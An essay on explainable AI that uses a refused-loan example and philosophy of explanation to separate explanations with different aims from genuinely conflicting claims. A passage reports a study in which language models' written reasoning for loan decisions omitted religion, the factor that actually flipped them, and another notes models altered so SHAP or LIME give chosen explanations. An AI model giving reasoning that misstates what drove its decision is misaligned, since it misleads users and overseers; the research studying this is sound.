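# When Explanations of AI Systems Disagree: Different Aims or Conflicting Claims

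## What does it mean for two explanations of an AI system to disagree?

Explainable artificial intelligence and interpretability are overlapping fields that study why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Engineers design how a modern AI system learns but don't choose what it learns, so even they can't find the reasons for its decisions by reading the code. Researchers have developed many methods for finding those reasons. Two methods applied to the same system often give different answers, and it isn't always obvious whether the answers conflict.

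Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants between 0 and 1, and lends to those who score 0.50 or above. One applicant earns €41,000 a year, somewhat more than the average applicant. She scores 0.46, and the bank turns her down. Four people explain the refusal.

- A data scientist at the bank runs a feature attribution method, which gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. The average applicant scores 0.62. Her debts took 0.17 off that figure, her short time in her job took off another 0.03, and her income added 0.04.
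- The bank's letter to the applicant contains a counterfactual: with €3,000 more income, she would have got the loan.
- An interpretability researcher opens up the network and reports a circuit, meaning a part of the network that she claims carries out a particular behaviour. A handful of internal units respond to debt relative to income, and later units lower the score when that ratio is high.
- An outside auditor never looks inside. He submits several thousand pairs of applications, identical except for the postcode, and finds that the network approves applicants from one district 4 percentage points less often. The applicant lives there.

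The applicant who asks why the bank refused her now has four answers: her debts, her income, the ratio between them, and her address. The attribution and the counterfactual can both be right about her income, even though the data scientist says it raised her score and the letter says it was too low. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, who earns less than she does, while the counterfactual compares her with herself on a slightly higher income.

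It is harder to see how the remaining answers fit together. The ratio depends on debts and income together, so a method that only scores inputs separately has to divide the ratio's effect between them somehow. A 4-point gap across thousands of applicants does not show whether this applicant is one of the few whose result would change with her address.

### Networks, activations and interventions

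A neural network is a long calculation in layers. The input is a list of numbers, here income, debts and so on. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces a score. Training adjusts the weights over many past cases until the outputs are close to the correct ones. After that, the weights stay the same for every applicant, but the activations, which are the numbers the units produce, differ from one applicant to the next.

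Large language models work on the same principle at a much larger scale. Most are transformers, a design in which every layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on model internals, points out that this makes transformers easier to analyse, because a researcher can split the running total into each component's contribution.

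An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, made to see how it affects the output. The auditor's swap of postcodes is an intervention on the input. The circuit researcher can intervene inside the network by setting a unit's activation to zero, or replacing it with the value the unit had for a successful applicant, and then letting the network finish the calculation. Barez and colleagues count research as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. Without an intervention, the researcher may know only that certain units tend to be active when the score is low. In *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, Zhong (2026) notes that an account of association is not automatically a causal one.

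### What each method takes in and returns

Feature attribution takes in the model, one input and usually something to compare that input with. It returns one number per input feature. SHAP, among the most widely used of these methods, splits a prediction $f(x_0)$ into

$$f(x_0) = \Phi_1(x_0) + \dots + \Phi_d(x_0) + E(f(X)),$$

where $\Phi_j(x_0)$ is the share that goes to feature $j$ and $E(f(X))$ is the average prediction. The data scientist's figures follow this pattern: −0.17 − 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.62 = 0.46. LIME, another common method, fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input and explains the prediction by means of the simpler model. Different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

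A counterfactual explanation also starts from one input, but returns another input, close to the original, for which the outcome changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which introduced the method, also used the example of a refused loan, where an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have needed £45,000. Several counterfactuals can hold for one decision. The applicant with the score of 0.46 might also have cleared the threshold by paying off part of her debts, and a letter telling her so would have been just as correct. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) treat this as the clearest example of their more general claim that explanations of a single decision are almost never unique.

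A probe is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activations. A researcher trains it on activations from many labeled inputs and can check its predictions. For example, a probe might be able to tell from the middle layer whether an applicant has children, although the application form has no question about children. This would show that the information is available in the activations. Finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

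Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with a nuisance that anyone who inspects individual units runs into, which is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$, each $\phi_i$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on that input, zero for most of the dictionary. Researchers get back the dictionary, along with a short list of active entries for any input they care to examine. They still have to work out what each entry stands for. Note that "feature" has changed its meaning here. In attribution a feature is an item of the input, such as income, while in work on SAEs it is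 a learned direction inside the network. Two people who argue over whether income is "an important feature" of the bank's model may be having a verbal dispute, an apparent disagreement that arises because they use a word in different senses.

To find a circuit, a researcher needs a behaviour to explain and access to the network's internal calculations. The result is a diagram of components and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit research. Some researchers look for a minimal set of components that can reproduce a capability across a whole dataset, while others trace how the network reached its output on one particular query. So the circuit for refusals in general and the circuit for one particular refusal could be different diagrams without either being wrong.

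Behavioural evaluation tests a model using only its inputs and outputs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers and judge synthetic applications, 2,500 in all. For each attribute suspected of affecting decisions, they had a language model write two versions of an application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing or reversing it, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean such a systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. They also warn that the two versions may differ in more than the intended attribute.

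Language models add another source of explanation because they can write out reasoning before they answer. In one pair from the same experiment, the applications had identical financial details and differed by a sentence about religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its written reasoning, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern for the rejected application, but the same ratio was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness for the approved one. Neither text gave religion as a reason, and only 12.4% of responses did so across all the decisions that flipped with religion. Such examples are why researchers worry about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to what seems plausible. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat the written reasoning as another output to check.

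### Explanandum, aim, form and claim

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sorts explanation methods by what someone wants to explain, to whom, by what instrument and for what goal. On this account, the methods differ because their users have different goals. LIME suits someone who wants to understand predictions in one region of the data, and a counterfactual suits someone who wants to know how a model's inputs relate to its outputs. This account is close to explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations of one thing can each be correct because they serve different aims.

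Different aims seem to account for much of the variety in explanations of AI systems, but not all of it, because two people with the same aim can still make incompatible claims about the same model. To allow for such conflicts, we can separate four aspects of any explanation. The explanandum is the thing to explain, such as one prediction, one behaviour or a general ability. The explanatory aim is the purpose the explanation serves, such as predicting, repairing, auditing or contesting the model's behaviour. The form is the kind of object given as the explanation. The claim is what has to be true of the system for the explanation to be correct. Buchholz's questions cover the explanandum, the aim and, roughly, the form. They also cover the audience, but not the claim.

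| Account of the refusal | Explanandum | Aim | Form | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Why she scored 0.46 when the average is 0.62 | Helping bank staff check the model | One number per input feature | Her debts contribute most to the gap |
| Counterfactual | What would have turned the refusal into an approval | Helping her contest or change the result | A sentence about a changed application | At €44,000, with all else equal, she reaches 0.50 |
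| Circuit | How the network gets from debts and income to a lower score | Repairing the model or predicting it | A diagram of internal parts | These units track the ratio and lower the score |
| Audit | How approvals vary with postcode | Checking for unequal treatment | Approval rates | Changing only the postcode lowers approvals by 4 points |

Two explanations can differ in any of the four:

- In explanandum: "her debts lowered her score" concerns one decision, and "debts lower most applicants' scores" concerns a general pattern.
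- In aim: a developer reads an attribution plot to find a faulty data field, and a regulator reads the same plot to find out whether the bank had acceptable grounds.
- In form: "her debts took 0.17 off the score" is a sentence, and a bar of length 0.17 on a chart conveys the same thing.
- In claim: "her postcode made no difference to the result" and "with another postcode she would have got the loan" cannot both be true.

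Only the postcode pair contains a contradiction. *Explanation for Whom?*, the source of the developer and regulator example, observes that two such readers can study the same plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. They may agree on every fact about the model but have different questions. Zhong lists why, why-not, what-if, how-to and global-pattern questions, and a refused applicant could sensibly ask all five.

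People routinely take an explanation to claim more than it does, so its claims need careful reading. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also work. The bank's advice is a counterfactual explanation, and it guarantees neither. For one common type of model, the researchers plotted a case in which changing working hours by more than the counterfactual suggested brought back the unfavourable prediction.

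SHAP scores can lead to a similar mistake. Günther and colleagues give an example from a model of heart disease. Among patients similar to one patient, the SHAP scores for age rise with age, but raising that patient's own age, with everything else fixed, lowers the predicted risk. Neither method is broken, though a doctor who saw both results might well conclude that one was. A plot of the SHAP scores for age covers only the share of the prediction that goes to age, and the shares of the other features can also shift when age changes. The plot would match the prediction exactly only if the model were a sum of separate effects, one per feature.

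### Why the difference matters in practice

The claims in the four accounts of the refusal are compatible, but a small addition could make them conflict. Suppose the circuit researcher adds that only debts and income affect the score, for all the bank's applicants. The auditor has changed only the postcode on applications to the same network and seen approvals fall. This is a genuine conflict, meaning that two claims about the same system, behaviour and conditions cannot both be true, so at least one of the two people has made a mistake.

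It then matters whether explanations differ because they have different aims, so that several can be correct, or because they conflict in this way, since the two cases call for different responses. If the bank's compliance officer sees an attribution in which income counts in the applicant's favour and a letter telling the applicant that more income is needed, she needs to decide which account suits which reader, and looking for a faulty method would waste her time. But if she treats the auditor's result and the researcher's stronger claim as two perspectives, the bank will keep lending by postcode while its files contain a claim that it doesn't. Sometimes she won't be able to tell with confidence which case she faces, because the available evidence fits both accounts or because one of them reflects the method more than the model.

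Institutions will probably face this choice often under European law. As Günther and colleagues set out, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. For stand-alone systems, the Article 13 requirement applies from 2 December 2027. Data protection law separately requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions. A lender may therefore have to keep one explanation of its model for its own staff and give another to the applicant, and a lawyer can compare the two.

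## When can different explanations of the same thing all be correct?

Explanatory pluralism is older than explainable AI. Most of the arguments for it date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when biologists and philosophers of science noticed that one "why?" question could have several correct answers. Their examples involve apples, birdsong and cash registers, which are easier to think about than neural networks because hardly anyone disputes the facts and the only puzzle is how the answers relate.

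### Why this rather than that

A why-question usually contains an unspoken comparison. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) distinguished three ways to hear the standard example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question may be why it was Adam who ate the apple, why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but doesn't explain why he chose the apple over other fruit. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class.

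Whether there is an explanation at all can depend on the contrast class. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose every member of the son's country club has untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he is the one with paresis. That question has no answer, although the facts about the son are the same. The contrast also matters for the loan applicant who scored 0.46. Her debts explain why she scored lower than the average applicant, but not why she scored lower than a neighbour who owes exactly as much and got the loan. Her short time in her job might explain that difference.

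Van Fraassen writes a why-question as

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle,$$

where $P_k$ is the thing that happened, $X$ is the contrast class and $R$ is a relevance relation, which fixes the kind of factor the questioner is after. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to hear something like "we're expecting company". If he and his son are rewiring the house, he wants to hear about switches and current. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It is correct only if $P_k$ is true, the other members of $X$ are false, $A$ is true, and $A$ is relevant in the way that $R$ requires.

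The questioner chooses $X$ and $R$, but whether $A$ is true doesn't depend on anyone's choice. So correct answers to different questions can't contradict each other, because they are all true. Pluralism is right about this much. But knowing that two people asked different questions doesn't help us judge whether the answers they got were true.

Correct explanations cannot always be combined into one. Van Fraassen takes an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which four people give the cause of a death on the road. The physician says multiple haemorrhage, the barrister says the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder says a defective brake block, and the civic planner says the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and asks what would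 have happened with better brakes. Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense these answers cannot be combined, and calls them "competing counterfactuals". That phrase could mislead, because the two counterfactuals are consistent. It may well be true that either lower shrubs alone or better brakes alone would have prevented the crash. The answers can't be combined because a single thought experiment can't both hold the brakes fixed and vary them.

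Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory puts too few limits on the relevance relation $R$. If the questioner may count anything as relevant, then anything can explain anything. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, shares the worry and shows how facts about a machine learning model set limits. If an applicant asks which applications close to hers the model would have approved, a relevant answer has to draw on where the model's boundary between approval and refusal lies, whatever her interests are. Van Fraassen also requires explanatory factors to be ones that science recognises as relevant, and lets context choose only among those. The objection may still succeed against his theory as a full account of good explanation, but it does not undermine the more modest point about contrasts.

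### Four questions about one behaviour

In 1963 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions that biologists ask about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops over an animal's life, how it evolved, and what it is good for. In *Classic contributions*, Bergman and Beehner credit him with sparing the field many fruitless debates by making clear that answers to the four questions complement each other.

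Different explanations of the same thing can all be correct when they answer different questions about it, or when they describe different steps in one process. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Tinbergen's Questions* uses the example of birdsong. A bird sings because longer days have changed its hormone levels, and also because air is passing through its singing organ. Both explain how singing works, and they are compatible because the hormonal change is an earlier step in the same process. A biologist could add that the bird learned its song from adults when it was young, that singing attracts mates and keeps rivals away, and that the species descends from birds with simpler songs. All of these explanations can be true of the same bird at the same time.

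The biologist Paul Sherman argued in 1988 that hypotheses compete only when they answer the same one of Tinbergen's four questions, and that biologists were wasting effort by setting answers to different questions against each other. In some species, for example, birds feed chicks other than their own. One biologist says that they do it because begging chicks trigger feeding. Another says that they do it because the chicks are often their younger siblings, so helpers pass on shared genes. By Sherman's rule, these explanations do not compete, because the first describes what triggers the behavior and the second describes its benefit.

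Around the same time, however, Ian Jamieson and John Craig made a stronger claim about these birds. They suggested that natural selection had favoured adults that feed begging chicks in their own nest, but had never favoured helping itself. In their view, young adults that stay near another bird's nest respond to begging in the same way. This evolutionary claim contradicts the claim that helping spread because it benefited relatives. Anyone who dismissed it as a point about triggers would be using the four questions to avoid a real disagreement. Under Sherman's rule, biologists should instead compare the two evolutionary claims and look for evidence.

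### Three levels of a calculation

In his 1982 book, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementational level describes the physical parts.

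Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. Addition is the right operation because an empty basket should cost nothing, the order in which the cashier enters items shouldn't affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithm might be the one children learn at school, which starts with the rightmost digits and carries. The implementation could be toothed wheels in an old machine or electronics in a new one. All three descriptions are correct explanations of how the register arrived at a total of €17.40.

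Wheels and electronics can carry out the same procedure, so an explanation at one level doesn't fully determine the explanation at another. But within a level, only one answer can be correct once the question is specific enough. "It adds digit by digit and carries" and "it counts up one cent at a time" can't both describe how this register worked out this total. Entering larger prices could show which is true, because counting would take longer as the prices grew.

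Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applied Marr's three levels to AI models. The task, such as classifying images, belongs to the computational level, and the network's architecture belongs to the algorithmic level. The implementational level covers the hardware and the settings that engineers choose before training. Yao also added a social level above these, for the role the system plays among people. Placing architecture at the algorithmic level seems imprecise, because two networks with the same architecture can learn quite different algorithms from different data.

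### Whether answers to different questions constrain each other

Tinbergen's and Marr's schemes leave open how the answers to different questions affect one another. Bergman and Beehner point out that the relationship among Tinbergen's four questions was never established. One could conclude that the relationship doesn't matter and that researchers can work on each question independently. On this insulated form of pluralism, a finding about mechanism is never a reason to revise a claim about function.

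The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell argued against this in the early 2000s, partly in response to Sherman, and called her alternative integrative pluralism. Her main example is the division of labour in insect colonies, where some workers tend the young while others forage. In some models it arises from inherited differences in how readily workers take up a task, in others from learning, and in others from where in the nest a worker happens to find something to do. The models themselves don't conflict, because each describes what one factor would do if it acted alone. But in a real colony several factors act at once. To explain that colony, a biologist has to work out how much each factor contributes and how the factors interact, so a finding about one limits the possible explanations of the others' roles.

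An answer to one of Tinbergen's questions can also constrain the answer to another. Suppose a rough division of labour appears as soon as workers with different inherited thresholds share a nest. This would count against an evolutionary explanation in which natural selection had to build the division of labour from nothing, even though that explanation answers a different question. The more limited claim that selection refined the division of labour could still be true.

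For explanations of AI systems, integrative pluralism is much safer than insulated pluralism. The bank's network produces its approvals only through its internal calculation, so a finding about what that calculation depends on has consequences for what an auditor should observe. When the circuit researcher and the auditor disagree about postcodes, an integrative pluralist has to go back and find the mistake, whereas an insulated pluralist could label one finding "internal" and the other "behavioural" and leave the conflict unresolved.

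### Where complementarity runs out

Integration may also fail because the explanations contradict each other, yet scientists keep using them all. Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of physics, examined the best-known case in a 2011 paper, *One phenomenon, many models*. Physicists have dozens of models of the atomic nucleus, and some start from incompatible assumptions about it.

The liquid drop model treats the nucleus like a drop of fluid, in which each proton or neutron interacts strongly with its immediate neighbours. Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, so they contribute less to holding the nucleus together. With a few corrections, such as one for the electrical repulsion between protons, the model gives good estimates of the energy that binds nuclei of different sizes. It also gives a natural picture of fission as a drop that stretches and splits. But it doesn't explain why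 nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126) are unusually stable. The shell model explains those numbers by treating each particle as moving almost independently through an average field produced by all the others, with the particles filling shells much as electrons do in an atom.

A particle in the nucleus can't both interact strongly with its neighbours at every moment, as in one model, and move almost independently of them, as in the other. Morrison argues that calling the two models perspectives on the nucleus doesn't help, because it doesn't tell us what the nucleus is like. She considers it relatively unproblematic to use several models of turbulent flow side by side, but in the nuclear case she takes the inconsistency as a sign that physicists lack theoretical insight into the nucleus.

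A pluralist can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that the nucleus behaves as if it were a drop for binding energies and as if it had shells for the special numbers. These weaker claims are compatible, but they describe where each model predicts well, not what the particles are doing. People who explain AI systems can weaken their claims in the same way. For instance, they can take a LIME explanation to mean only that the network behaves roughly like LIME's simpler model near one input. That may be enough to predict the network's behavior, but repairing the network probably requires knowing what its parts really do.

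### One network, one causal history

Monists about explanation think that talk of perspectives makes the matter more mysterious than it is. Some are monists about the form that explanations take. According to *Scientific Explanation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most recent discussion has assumed that scientific explanation has a single form at a suitably abstract level. Philosophers have not agreed on what that form is. Monism about the facts that explanations report matters more for AI. David Lewis, for example, held in a 1986 essay that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. An event has one causal history, and different explanations report different parts of it.

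This view suits neural networks better than birds. Nobody will ever have a complete record of the processes in a singing bird, but the bank can store the network's weights, repeat the calculation behind the score of 0.46 and read every intermediate number. The weights came from one training run on one set of past cases. If two explanations of the score disagree about the calculation or the training, at least one is wrong, and in principle someone can check which.

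There is a further argument for monism in Räz, who points out that a complete description of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs entails every particular counterfactual about it. Suppose that a smaller lender scores applicants by the formula

$$s = 0.30 + 0.01\,i - 0.02\,d,$$

where $i$ is income and $d$ is debts, both in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 12 scores 0.46. The formula implies that €4,000 more income would bring her to 0.50, and that €2,000 less debt would do the same. Anyone who has the formula can work out as many such statements as they like, and none of them can contradict another. For a model this simple, Räz thinks, separate counterfactual explanations are superfluous.

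Pluralists reply that a complete history isn't yet an explanation. Van Fraassen imagines an omniscient being who knows the whole network of causes. If this being has no particular interests and never thinks of events as belonging to kinds, no why-question ever arises for it. If it does have interests, its questions depend on context just as ours do, and it differs from us only in always having the information to answer them. In an earlier example of his, the extinction of the Irish elk depended on its speed, the contact area of its hooves, its food supply and much else, and a difference in some of these would have saved it. The usual explanation mentions only that females preferred males with large antlers, and that the antlers were a burden in the animal's surroundings. The complete history includes the antlers but doesn't single them out. Similarly, a full printout of the bank's calculation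 would contain thousands of numbers that all affected the applicant's score, without singling any out.

Räz agrees with the pluralist here, for a more practical reason. The entire history of an output includes the model, the training process, the training data and how people produced each of them. No one can take all that in, so anyone explaining the output has to leave facts out, average over them or deliberately distort them. Distortion is the difficult case for the monist. Accurate extracts from a true history can't contradict each other, but a simplified account that distorts the history isn't literally an extract, so two such accounts can contradict each other in the same way the nuclear models do.

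Part of this dispute is about the word "explanation". A monist can accept that the complete history is only the material for explanations, and van Fraassen accepts that this material is enough to answer any specific request. Both sides can then agree that there is one set of facts about the network, that people's interests determine which facts they ask for, and that correct explanations never contradict one another. They can still disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, a question that matters particularly for sparse autoencoders.

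### How pluralism entered work on AI

Several authors have brought these ideas into explainable AI since 2021. They all show fairly convincingly that people want different things from explanations. Showing that the explanations people receive are compatible requires a further argument, and some authors do more than others to provide one.

Yao comes closest to integrative pluralism. He starts from the philosopher James Woodward's idea that one thing causes another if manipulating the first changes the second, or at least changes its probability. Explanations are useful because they show people where to intervene, and he distinguishes four types by where the intervention would be:

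- Diagnostic-explanations identify the mechanisms in a model that led to a particular output. Yao puts SHAP and LIME here.
- Expectation-explanations describe general regularities in what a model does, for example guarantees that follow from a simple architecture.
- Explication-explanations make a model's output understandable to the person who receives it.
- Role-explanations concern the model's place in society, including regulation and human oversight, and whether anyone should be using it in that place at all.

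Yao illustrates the differences between types of explanation with a wrong prescription. Finding out that the person who wrote it is a doctor is enough to show that she was entitled to write prescriptions. Her qualification doesn't explain what went wrong, though, so someone has to check her judgement and her diagnostic tools. Yao insists that no type replaces another, but also that they depend on each other. An explanation that a customer finds clear has to match the mechanism that a correct diagnosis would reveal, which gives a reason to reject a clear explanation that misdescribes the model. The taxonomy is less help when two explanations of the same type disagree. SHAP and LIME are both diagnostic, so if they disagree about one prediction, sorting them by type doesn't resolve the disagreement.

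Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, attack the belief that researchers only have to find the single best explanation technique and its best settings. Their main example is whether a counterfactual explanation should include age. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a loan next time, it doesn't help her to learn that she would have got it if she were ten years younger. If she wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, that may be exactly what she needs. Freiesleben and König conclude that the purposes generally conflict. In this case, though, the explanations that serve them can both be true, because each makes such a narrow claim. "€3,000 more income would have been enough" and "ten years younger would have been enough" describe the same model's output for two different inputs.

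Freiesleben and König also reject the idea that explanation methods can be wrong. Other researchers had shown how to alter a model slightly so that SHAP or LIME returns almost any desired explanation. Freiesleben and König argue that the methods still describe the formal aspect of the model they were built to describe, and that no simple explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a complex model. This makes the outputs of all methods compatible, but it has a drawback similar to the one in the nuclear case. A SHAP score, if the software computes it correctly, is the number that the definition of SHAP yields, but the data scientist at the bank wants to conclude something about why the network refused the applicant, and that conclusion can be false. Freiesleben and König themselves take the manipulated models as evidence that current explanations are very hard to interpret, and they recommend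 drawing on more diverse evidence.

Buchholz's argument for compatibility is the most general and the weakest. He infers from his means-end account that methods diverge because people disagree about ends, which is a plausible history of much of the field. But he also allows that several methods will usually suit one end, however precisely anyone specifies it. If two of them give an applicant contradictory claims about the same decision, their suitability gives her no reason to believe either. In a similar case, which his paper uses for another purpose, Anne believes that a bank turned her down because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Her belief is false whether she wants to contest the decision or just understand it.

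Räz is the most careful of these authors about what pluralism can establish. He agrees that there are many notions of both interpretability and scientific explanation, but warns against arguing from one to the other. Machine learning isn't the same as science, so explanations of machine learning models might not come in several irreducible kinds even if scientific explanations do. An account of a model also isn't a good explanation just because it fits a philosopher's theory. He notes that many bad explanations satisfy the theory that to explain something is to deduce it from laws and initial conditions. He hopes researchers will eventually identify a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but says nobody has done so yet.

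His warning also applies to the examples in this section. Biologists who accept that hormones and mate attraction both explain birdsong have much independent evidence for each. If the bank's staff cite Tinbergen to defend two conflicting reports on their network, they are assuming that both reports are correct without that kind of evidence.

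## How can a difference of aim be told from a conflict of claims?

Two reports on the same network can use the same word for different findings, so reading them side by side may not show whether they conflict until someone restates them. A system much smaller than the bank's network is enough to show how to do this.

A fire alarm has two smoke detectors, A and B, in the same room. In ordinary use, smoke reaches both or neither, so they turn on and off together, and the alarm sounds when they are on. Two engineers, Ruth and Karl, want to know what A contributes. Ruth waits until smoke has turned both detectors on, then switches A off. The alarm keeps sounding, so she reports that A does nothing. Karl switches on A alone in clean air. The alarm sounds, so he reports that A sets it off. If A does nothing, it can't set off the alarm, so one of them seems to have made a mistake.

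Neither explanation is wrong, as far as the experiments go. The alarm follows the rule "A OR B", so it outputs 1 whenever at least one detector is on. Removing A changes nothing when B is on, but A alone is enough to set off the alarm when B is off.

### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for finding out whether people are arguing only about words. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves along the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? If "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue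 about.

James's solution depends on someone noticing the two senses and defining them, which is often difficult. The method of elimination needs no definitions:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about. The disagreement has to be about more than words, and it has to be part of the original dispute.
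3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first would lead reasonable people to settle the second. Chalmers excludes sentences that would settle the larger disagreement only by fixing what the banned word means. For example, astronomers might end an argument about whether Pluto is a planet by ruling on what "planet" means, without anyone learning anything about Pluto.

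In the fire alarm case, we ban the words "does nothing" and "produces". Ruth then has to write that switching A off leaves the output at 1 when B is on, and Karl that switching A on raises the output from 0 to 1 when B is off. Each can accept the other's statement, and if neither has anything to add, the dispute is over.

But Ruth may have meant something stronger, that A makes no difference to the alarm under any conditions. She can say this without the banned words and Karl will still disagree, and his experiment shows that he is right. The method's result therefore depends on which claim she meant by "A does nothing". Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, which arise from both a difference over a word and a difference over facts. I expect many disputes about AI systems are of this kind.

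Chalmers describes a shortcut for disputes about what something is, which he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose the engineers argue about what makes a detector important. They can call a detector important₁ if losing it during a fire would silence the alarm, and important₂ if it can set off the alarm alone. Detector A is important₂ but not important₁. Chalmers thinks little of substance then depends on whether A is *really* important. He recommends asking what the word is needed for, and then finding out which property serves that purpose. An engineer who worries about missed fires needs importance₁, and one who worries about false alarms needs importance₂.

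As Chalmers presents it, the method requires judgment. In the second step, someone has to decide whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal, and if that isn't clear, they have to ban more words and try again. Sometimes they run out of words. For example, two people can agree on every non-moral fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is right. After a ban on "right", "ought" and similar words, they may have no way left to state their disagreement, but that doesn't show that they never had one. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes and thinks that only a few very basic concepts give rise to them.

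Sometimes people can't set the word aside because the wording itself matters, as in laws and contracts. A court deciding what counts as "the main elements of the decision" under the AI Act can't avoid the phrase. Agreement can also be purely verbal. If two attribution methods both rank debt as "important" but the word means something different in each, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

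### Which question each report answers

The philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson proposed in 2014 that a merely verbal dispute is a defect in a conversation. Such a dispute occurs when "we cannot identify a mutually agreed-upon question that both parties attempt to address" (quoted in Miller 2022, *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*). Miller describes a pub conversation in which one person says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote and another insists that it was 69.8%. Both figures are correct, because the first speaker means the Alaskan primary and the second means the Hawaiian one.

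This account fits Ruth and Karl well. Ruth's experiment shows what happens if A fails during a fire, and Karl's shows what happens if A goes off by mistake. They might use every word in the same sense and still seem to contradict each other, because each assumes the other is answering the same question.

It also helps to prevent the common mistake of thinking that a verbal dispute must have been about nothing. Both questions about the alarm, for example, matter to anyone who sleeps in the building. Balcerak Jackson held that people in a merely verbal dispute may be addressing questions that are well worth answering. Knoll (2021) defends a refined version of this view in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*. She argues that whether a dispute is merely verbal is logically independent of whether its question is substantive, although one can be evidence about the other.

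Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, complains that Balcerak Jackson's account leaves a crucial question implicit at best, and Miller agrees that it never explains what the parties do share. Miller proposes that they share a common ground, which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation and believes the others accept. In a merely verbal dispute, both statements already belong to the common ground, but the speakers don't notice. By this standard, the engineers' dispute isn't merely verbal until they have shown each other their results, because until then Ruth has no reason to accept what Karl saw.

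Becker argues in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes* that talking past each other and not really disagreeing can each occur without the other. Suppose, in a worse situation, that Ruth concludes from her test that nobody ever connected A to the alarm, and Karl concludes from his that nobody ever connected B. They have been talking past each other, because they were answering different questions, but they also hold contradictory beliefs about the wiring. Pointing out that they had different questions in mind wouldn't change that.

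### When two explanations of a network are incompatible

In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation usually consists of an algorithm and a mapping that shows where in the neural network the algorithm runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this combination a computational abstraction. They count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplification strategy but propose different computational abstractions. The simplification strategy is how researchers reduce a network to something simpler. For example, they may first find a circuit and then interpret it, or first choose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

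Méloux and colleagues wrote this definition with explanatory pluralism in mind. They accept that explanations often coexist because they have different goals or simplify in different ways. They held the goal and the way of simplifying fixed, so neither could account for the differences between explanations. They still found a great many differences in experiments on very small networks.

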